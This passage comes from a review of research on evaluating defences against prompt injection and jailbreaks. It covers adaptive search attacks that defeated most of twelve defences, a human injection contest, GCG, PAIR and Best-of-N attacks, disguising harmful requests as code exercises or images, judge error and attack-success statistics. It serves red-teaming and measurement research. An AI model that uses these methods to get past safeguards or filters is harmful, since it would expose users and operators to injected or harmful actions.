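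The rise from 1% to above 95% is the study's most striking result, but the 1% was partly due to another defence. Spotlighting had been added to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which had a static rate of 5% on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%.

The next table gives results for two models on the same AgentDojo test. GPT-5 Mini has no static column because its static rate was 0% in every row, including the row with no defence.

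| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
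| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

A developer who tested any of these defences only on GPT-5 Mini with the static attack could have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make a model no more robust than it is without them. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it. The difference may be partly luck, since Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario and report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a search with a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested.

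PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it installed, the assistant completed only 39.2% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74.2% without it. It is unclear how much of that resistance would remain if PIGuard's makers tuned it to block harmless material less often.

### The contest

More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes by writing injections for AgentDojo tasks. They watched the assistant's reasoning and actions and tried again, without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

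Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios both had tried. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario independently and the search had one run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and the automated attack therefore had fairly similar success rates, and the group's advantage may have come largely from its size.

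The share of contest submissions that succeeded depended on who kept playing as well as on the defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it, but this does not show that Spotlighting helps attackers. Contestants differed in skill, and because the prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations.

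### Why the twelve numbers are not a ranking

Nasr and colleagues write that their robustness numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". They followed each defence's original test where they could, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it. The 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers is for harmful requests, using a reinforcement learning attack, while the 71% against PIGuard is for prompt injections, using a search attack. Readers cannot tell from these numbers which defence is better, or even which problem is harder.

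The AgentDojo rows are more comparable because they share tasks and an attack method, but the defences' ranking still depends on the model. Spotlighting has the highest success rate of the seven defences on Gemini and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini.

The retest is strong evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text, but it provides little evidence about defences that restrict the assistant's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, which fix what the assistant will do before it reads any outside material. They reasoned that the attack is bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. Five of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL, but their reason for leaving it out seems sound. Nasr and colleagues add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce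 what an assistant can do.

### Is the attacker too powerful?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results may exaggerate the danger to ordinary users. Few criminals would make 800 queries to attack one person's calendar. The phishing-page evasions described earlier used cropping and blurring, without optimisation. A scenario also counts as a success if any of the attempts works, whereas a user may encounter only one of them. A 90% success rate therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten users who receive a malicious message will be harmed.

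In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) call the retest a valuable worst-case test but say that other researchers cannot easily repeat it, partly because people helped to create many of the attacks.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. As in cryptography, they assume a capable attacker who knows the design, so that the attacker's limitations don't affect the result. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not qualify.

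The reply convincingly answers developers who claimed near-zero attack success rates without stating limits on the attacker. It is less useful to a company choosing between two imperfect defences, because a defence that makes an attack require ten times the resources may deter most of the people who would try it.

The study's figures suggest that the attacks took less effort than the objection assumes. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed to attack the stronger combinations. On the MetaSecAlign model, PIGuard lowered the success rate from 96% to 64% and also raised the median from 37 queries to 93, a benefit that the success rate alone doesn't show.

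Ma and colleagues built a much weaker attacker to test how much of the effect would remain. It gets six rounds of revision for each target, with no information about the defence and no feedback except how often each version succeeded. On an assistant using GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from the static figure of 0% to 28.0%. That is well below the 71% on Gemini, though the models and tasks differ. Doubling the rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%. So the claim that static tests overstate a defence's strength does not depend on a well-resourced attacker, although the size of the overstatement does.

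### What attack costs would add

If researchers reported attack success at each number of queries, readers could judge a defence against the attacker they expect, much as robustness curves for images let them consider different perturbation budgets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in a chatbot's instructions and let an automated attacker make ten attempts per round to extract them. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had fully broken, but most had begun to leak, scoring up to 0.7 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. In longer runs, filtering the input failed at round 39, while placing security rules before and after the other instructions lasted until round 277. A table of final outcomes would list both as broken and omit this difference. Each breakthrough was sudden, however, so luck may account for part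 of the gap.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports that an attack took about four minutes per harmful behaviour on one consumer graphics card. The eight full tests took 165 hours. A hobbyist could therefore run this kind of attack, or test a defence against it.

Studies that report a cost per attack should also report how often the attack works again. Suppose an attacker spends $20 developing an injection, sends it to 10,000 people and succeeds with 1% of them. The development cost is 20 cents per victim, and even a tenfold increase might not deter anyone. If the attack works on only one person's assistant, the same $20 is a much larger obstacle. Bayoumi and colleagues found that only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model worked when replayed once on a Llama model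 with the same defence. An attacker may therefore have to pay for a new attack on each model, but could still reuse it on the many customers of a product who share that model.

Costs are comparable only if the attackers had the same budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks.

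### A smaller gap in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven of the same defences on AgentDojo, using five static and six adaptive attacks. For each defence, it recorded the most successful attack of each type.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
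|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| **Mean of the seven defences** | **21.7%** | **41.8%** | **12.4%** | **23.9%** |

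The mean rose by 20.1 points on Qwen and 11.5 on Llama, or 15.8 points on average. In the earlier study, the mean for the seven defences tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 17% to 90%.

The gap is probably smaller mainly because the attackers were weaker. Several used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some were limited to 80, 200 or 260 queries. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed 800 queries. Ma and colleagues found that two reinforcement learning attackers, of the kind used by He and colleagues, did better against nearly every defence when trained for as long as their designers had intended.

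The results on undefended models are further evidence that the attacks were weak. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than 57.5% of cases on undefended Qwen or 35% on undefended Llama, even though He and colleagues had chosen cases where at least one simple static attack had already worked. An adaptive attacker that fails where a fixed template succeeded has not searched very well. These low rates also mean that even a useless defence could not have scored much worse. Relative to them, the seven defences did poorly, removing on average about 16 of the 57.5 points on Qwen and 11 of the 35 on Llama.

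However, some of the rise in attack success may come from switching to easier targets. The static figures cover 420 cases, while the adaptive figures cover 40 that were already known to be vulnerable. With 40 cases, each success also adds 2.5 percentage points to the attack success rate.

The averages hide changes in ranking, which matter most to someone choosing a defence. On Llama, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the seven defences under static attacks but the highest under adaptive ones, where it did no better than having no defence. Prompt Sandwiching had a middling result on static tests and hardly changed under adaptive attacks. Subtracting 15.8 points from every defence's static performance would not correct the ranking, because the error ranges from zero to more than 40 points.

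### Whether newer defences have held up

Some defences have held up against stronger attackers, mostly by limiting what the assistant can do. Ma and colleagues tested four of this type, including CaMeL, in which one model plans the actions from the user's request alone and another reads outside material but cannot act on it. They describe CaMeL as the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary task performance on four of the five models. DRIFT, which checks actions against a planned sequence, cut their attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 6.4%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 18 percentage points.

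Progent, which allows only actions that fit a policy drawn from the request, lowered task completion on AgentDojo by at most 7 points. When Ma and colleagues tested it with two models on a second set of tasks with more open-ended requests, each model completed fewer than 7% of ordinary tasks. The fourth defence, ROPE, blocks an action if its important details came from outside material. It stayed useful on both sets of tasks, but Ma and several of the same colleagues designed it, so it needs an independent test.

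RETA, a new defence from He and colleagues, trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The most successful of their six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama. But the same attacks succeeded at most 25% of the time against another defence, MetaSecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues had succeeded 96% of the time against a larger model with that defence. A stronger attack could therefore succeed against RETA much more often.

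To defend against jailbreaks, Bayoumi and colleagues combined reminders in the prompt with a check of the model's answer. Against this defence, a fixed set of prompts succeeded 9.7% of the time on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. On Qwen, most of the rise came from the extra attempts, not from reading the replies. These rates were still lower than those for the undefended models, which were 74.3% on Qwen and 47.7% on Llama.

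Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocks any answer containing text from the chatbot's hidden instructions, and report that nothing leaked in six runs of 500 rounds, with the filter alone or combined with other defences. However, their scorer looked for the secrets and instructions in nearly the same way as the filter, by searching for exact text. A secret that the chatbot revealed in altered form could have escaped both, so the test had little chance of finding a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends.

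Recent models also have stronger built-in defences. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the best adaptive attack succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on three Claude models, and that static templates were the weakest attack on all three. These rates count single attempts, so they cannot be compared with the rates of 90% and above in the twelve-defence retest, where the attacker had many attempts at each goal.

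*RAISED* (2026), which trains a model to resist injections, claims protection only against static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack in which the attacker never received a useful signal to improve on. The paper leaves that attack out of its robustness results because a failed run is not evidence of robustness.

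## How attack success is counted

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had at each goal and on who judged the results, and either can change which of two defences looks better. The best adaptive attack on three Claude models succeeded in 5% to 9% of single attempts, while the attackers who retested twelve chatbot defences reached more than 90% of their goals against most of them. These results may be closer than they look, because an attacker who succeeds in 5% of attempts can reach most goals by trying often enough.

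### One chance or 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) re-examines several published comparisons of jailbreak methods. In one, Huang and colleagues compared their own method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

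GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each request, then used the final string to get one answer. Generation Exploitation leaves the request's wording unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It took eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most promising answer, and a judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that choosing an answer this way lowers the success rate only modestly compared with judging every answer. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded.

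To see how much difference this makes, let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *K* of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 0.98. An attack that works one time in a hundred would therefore score 98% under the counting method Huang and colleagues used for Generation Exploitation, but 1% under the one they used for GCG.

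| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | nearly 100% |

The measured effect of a defence depends just as much on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a defence cuts the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1%. A tester who allows one attempt will report that it stops four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded. With 50 attempts, it lowers the success rate from 92.3% to 39.5%, and with 392 it appears to do almost nothing. All three results are correct, but the single-attempt figure suits an attacker who plants an injection in an email and never learns what happened, while the others suit a chatbot user who can keep asking.

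This does not show that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings from GCG's search and count a success if any of them worked. Even that would equalise only the number of answers. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, two attacks can use the same number of answers but very different amounts of computation, and each step of GCG needs gradient calculations that Generation Exploitation does not.

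In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment on Vicuna, another older open model, the ranking of two attacks reversed when both were given the same limit on answers. At first, an attack that sets the request inside a science-fiction story was allowed one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was allowed up to 25 answers, spread over five searches with separate starting points, and succeeded on 64%. When each attack was allowed at most five answers, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

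### When some requests are harder than others

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of attempts on average across 100 requests, and each request is attempted 50 times. If every request has a 20% chance per attempt, the attack will almost certainly succeed at least once on all 100. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, it will succeed on only 20. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives the highest success rate possible for that average, and the true rate is lower whenever the chance of success varies between requests.

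Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they took 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting Huang and colleagues had used. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average chance of success per attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, which controls how much a model varies its choice of words. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it also gave a small chance to requests that had practically none before. Over 49 attempts, a small chance becomes a likely success. Huang and colleagues had presented some settings as making the model more vulnerable. In the new results, most of the gain came from combining varied answers with many tries.

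One attack's success rate can also rise faster with extra attempts than another's. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attack that makes random changes to a request did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but was ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues use this variation to predict results that would be expensive to measure. They make *n* attempts at each request and fit a curve, a Beta distribution, to the spread of success chances. For a larger number of attempts *N*, their estimate is

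$$\text{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and *α* comes from the fitted curve. A small *α* means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. If half the requests have resisted 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts that about 20% will resist 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The method predicts what the same judge would report after 1,000 attempts, including the judge's mistakes.

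### Repeating the plain request

Many studies give a jailbreak dozens of attempts and compare it with a plain harmful request that gets one. Chu and colleagues did this for 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per method. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. The best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

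Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 again, this time sampling 50 answers to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak appears to add 57 percentage points when compared with sending each plain request once, but it adds about five when compared with sampling each one 50 times.

The five-point difference is only approximate because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. They expect the two judges to agree on most answers but did not check. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and users of a finished chatbot often cannot change the temperature setting. The paper also reports its setup inconsistently, with Llama 2 7B Chat and 50 answers per request in the main text but the 13B version and 49 answers in an appendix.

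Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When they sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 plain harmful requests once, none succeeded. When they collected 100 answers to each request, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, estimated about 42%. A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

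Using repeated plain requests as a baseline helps separate the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of persistence. Without that baseline, a developer might test a defence against a complicated jailbreak that works no better than repeating the request, and conclude that the defence withstands sophisticated attackers. The undefended model also needs to face the same number of attempts as the defended one.

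### Comparable quantities and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They liken a breach of conceptual coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

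Studies that allow the same number of attempts can still measure success differently. Some count a request as broken if any of several prompt templates works on it, while others report the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each break 40 of 100 requests, with no overlap, the success rate is 80% by the any-template rule and 40% by the best-template rule. Published papers have used the name "Top-1" for both measures.

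Attack success rates also differ in whether they count prompts that the model declined to answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that a tree-search attack succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Claude Fable 5. Counting only the attempts that the models answered, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Across this attack and one other, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of prompts and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. A model that declines more prompts can therefore look more robust without being much harder to break when it does answer. A guardrail that declines prompts can have the same effect.

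The second condition, valid measurement, can fail before anyone judges an answer if the test requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to break. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could help with a campaign, and did not ask it to do anything. On such a test, a defence that blocked every mention of politics would score better than one that applied the policy correctly.

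### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake. Let *a* be the true success rate of an attack. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It measures 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures imply the following error rates:

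| System | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

A reader would conclude that A is safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because that accuracy is the same for both systems.

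In practice, judges' error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. A defence might also change the judge's error rates by changing how the model writes. Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences retested earlier, trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to harmful requests, and a judge trained on fluent answers may misjudge it.

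The crudest judge looks for standard refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used it to score attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and it gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model following a detailed scoring guide gave the same attacks 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The crudest judge counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help the attacker. Switching to the language model moved these attacks from first place to last among the eight that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

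A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed answers as successes, independently each time, then even if the attack never works, 39.5% of goals will have at least one false success after 50 attempts, and 98% will after 392. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 plain requests 100 times, the refusal-phrase judge counted 100% of the requests as successes and a trained classifier counted 80%, compared with about 42% by informal reading. Checking every success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

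### Correcting the measured rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In the terms used here, it is

$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

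For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 0.5, so the false difference disappears.

To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the answers it scored, and a small sample leaves those estimates very uncertain. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from system A. Even if the measured rate of 46% is exact, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59% for the true rate. A study with so few labels could not detect a modest difference between two defences.

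Estimating the error rates on one system and using them for both saves work but can make the comparison less accurate. In the example, applying A's error rates to B gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.73. This widens the gap between the systems from an uncorrected 14 points to 23, when the true gap is zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a shared correction can favour the wrong system with apparent confidence, as it did in a test of two models answering biology questions. For one of the judges, TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Because the correction divides by this difference, a small value magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler advises researchers to report the difference for each model and to distrust a shared correction if it varies between them. The test measured correct answers, not attacks,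 but the arithmetic is the same.

### An audit of four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, compares automated judges' verdicts on attack results with human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen3 32B. They used plain requests and four attacks: GCG; a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores; PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request; and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

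StrongREJECT, the initial judge, scored all the answers. People then labelled answers it had flagged as harmful from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They judged willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3.

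Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the number of labelled answers as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger number is almost certainly right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers and paid labellers did another 4,272. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which again add up to 6,642, but it reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. Only about 22% were harmful, so people judged nearly four out of five of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged to be harmless.

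To test the other four judges, the researchers chose 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The judges' average accuracy across all requests is given as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a figure caption. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people.

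Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. At 57% accuracy on a balanced set, TPR − FPR is only 0.14, so Lee and colleagues' correction would multiply any error in the measured rate by about seven.

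The audit used a simpler correction. It multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In the example the researchers highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it, because its many attempts gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer.

But multiplying by precision can overcorrect. The measured rate times precision equals TPR × *a*, which is lower than the true rate whenever the judge misses real successes. The correction also assumes that each request produced only one flagged answer. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful, a single flagged answer is probably a false alarm. With ten, there is a 92% chance that at least one is harmful if the judge's mistakes are independent. Mistakes on answers to the same request are probably related, so the real chance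 may be lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as broken.

People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the audit cannot estimate how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, its TPR or FPR, or the true success rate of any attack. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 answers and people find that 22 of them are harmful. The true success rate is 2.2% if the other 900 are all harmless, but 6.7% if 5% of them (45 answers) are harmful.

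The same restriction affects the results for the other four judges. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge that was right about all 900 unflagged answers and only 55% of the flagged ones would have an overall accuracy of 95.5%. High agreement in earlier validation studies and near-chance accuracy in the audit could therefore both be correct. But the flagged answers determine an attack's success rate, so a judge with 95.5% overall accuracy could still get that rate badly wrong.

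The researchers left out the unflagged answers because labelling them all would have used up their budget on refusals. Labelling a random sample would have cost much less. If people read 300 of the 900 unflagged answers in this example and found none harmful, probably less than 1% of the unflagged answers would be harmful, and the true success rate would lie between 2.2% and about 3%.

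## Guardrails: which component refused

A judge's verdict shows whether a chatbot refused a harmful request, but not which part of the product refused it. A guardrail can block the request before the model receives it, or the model can decline it because of its safety training. Studies usually credit both kinds of refusal to the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and found that one guardrail's share of the refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what the guardrail had to read.

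### Counting blocks and refusals

The guardrail in the main tests was WildGuard, an open filter that reads only text. It either blocks a request and returns a fixed refusal message, or passes the request to the model unchanged, so no response can be both a guardrail block and a model refusal. Because the message is fixed, the tester can find every block by exact text match. An automated judge then decides which of the other responses are refusals. Both counts use stored responses, so the tester can re-analyse old experiments without running the model again.

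With *B* for the guardrail's blocks and *R* for the model's refusals,

$$\text{guardrail's share of refusals}=\frac{B}{B+R}$$

In one test, the researchers disguised 100 harmful requests as programming exercises and sent them to InternVL3 8B, an open model that reads text and images. The guardrail, WildGuard, blocked 28 before they reached the model, and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72. The guardrail therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%.

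The remaining 38 responses were 35 harmful answers and three that were neither harmful nor refusals. A second judge also found harmful content in 13 of the model's 34 refusals, where the model had declined and then partly answered, so the attack success rate was 48%. Counting only the model's 21 clean refusals raises the guardrail's share of all refusals from 45% (28 of 62) to 57% (28 of 49). For this attack, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the guardrail produced the minority of the refusals therefore depends on counting the partial answers as refusals. The sample is also small, and with 62 refusals, a 95% confidence interval for the 45% runs from about 33% to 57%.

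### Three settings and a fourth

The table gives WildGuard's results on InternVL3 and on Pixtral 12B, another open model, with 100 requests per test. The disguised requests were written as programming exercises or formal logic problems.

| What the attacker sends | What WildGuard reads | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, drawn as a picture | A fixed placeholder sentence | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 7–59% |
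| Disguised request, as text | The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| Disguised request, as text | The plain request behind it | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Plain request, as text | The plain request | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The paper's title comes from the first three rows. An attacker can create the conditions in either of the first two, but only a tester can create those in the third. A benchmark stores each harmful request in plain words, and the tester disguises it before sending it to the model. In the third row, the tester gave the model the disguised version and the guardrail the plain one. A deployed guardrail would never receive the plain version, because the attacker never sends it. Anyone who saw only the fall in attack success from 48% to 1% would think the guardrail had become much better at detecting disguised attacks.

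The fourth row, which comes from the paper's supplement, limits what the 41–45% means. When the harmful requests were in plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100, leaving none for the model to refuse. The guardrail accounted for a minority of refusals only against the two disguises. The fourth row is also the right comparison for the first, since both use plain requests and differ only in whether they are sent as text or as a picture.

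Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the first data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They then registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, and the predictions held.

### A benefit that fell from 63 points to 3

The same choice of text affected a defence called ECSO much more. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, designed it for models that refuse harmful requests in text but often comply when a picture comes with them. It has four steps:

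1. The model answers the request and picture as usual.
2. ECSO asks the model whether that answer is harmful. If the model replies no, the user gets the answer.
3. If the model replies yes, ECSO has it describe the picture in words.
4. The model answers again using the description instead of the picture, with an instruction to be harmless.

In the original tests on an early open model, ECSO raised the share of harmless responses by 37.6 percentage points for pictures that combined an image with harmful words.

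Steps 2 to 4 each include the user's request, so a tester has to choose between inserting the disguised request and inserting the plain request behind it. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They sent the disguised request as text and attached an unrelated picture, because ECSO does nothing without one. With the plain request in steps 2 to 4, attaching the picture lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 5%, an apparent benefit of 63 points. With the disguised request, the only version a real product would receive, the benefit was 3 points and not statistically significant.

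The 3-point reduction in attack success has a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 13-point reduction to a 7-point increase. When the researchers repeated the test, attack success fell by 11 points, from 65% to 54%, which was also not statistically significant. The 63-point reduction is slightly too high, because attaching the picture to the undefended model had already lowered attack success from 69% to 64%. Compared with the undefended model given the same picture, ECSO's apparent benefit was 59 points.

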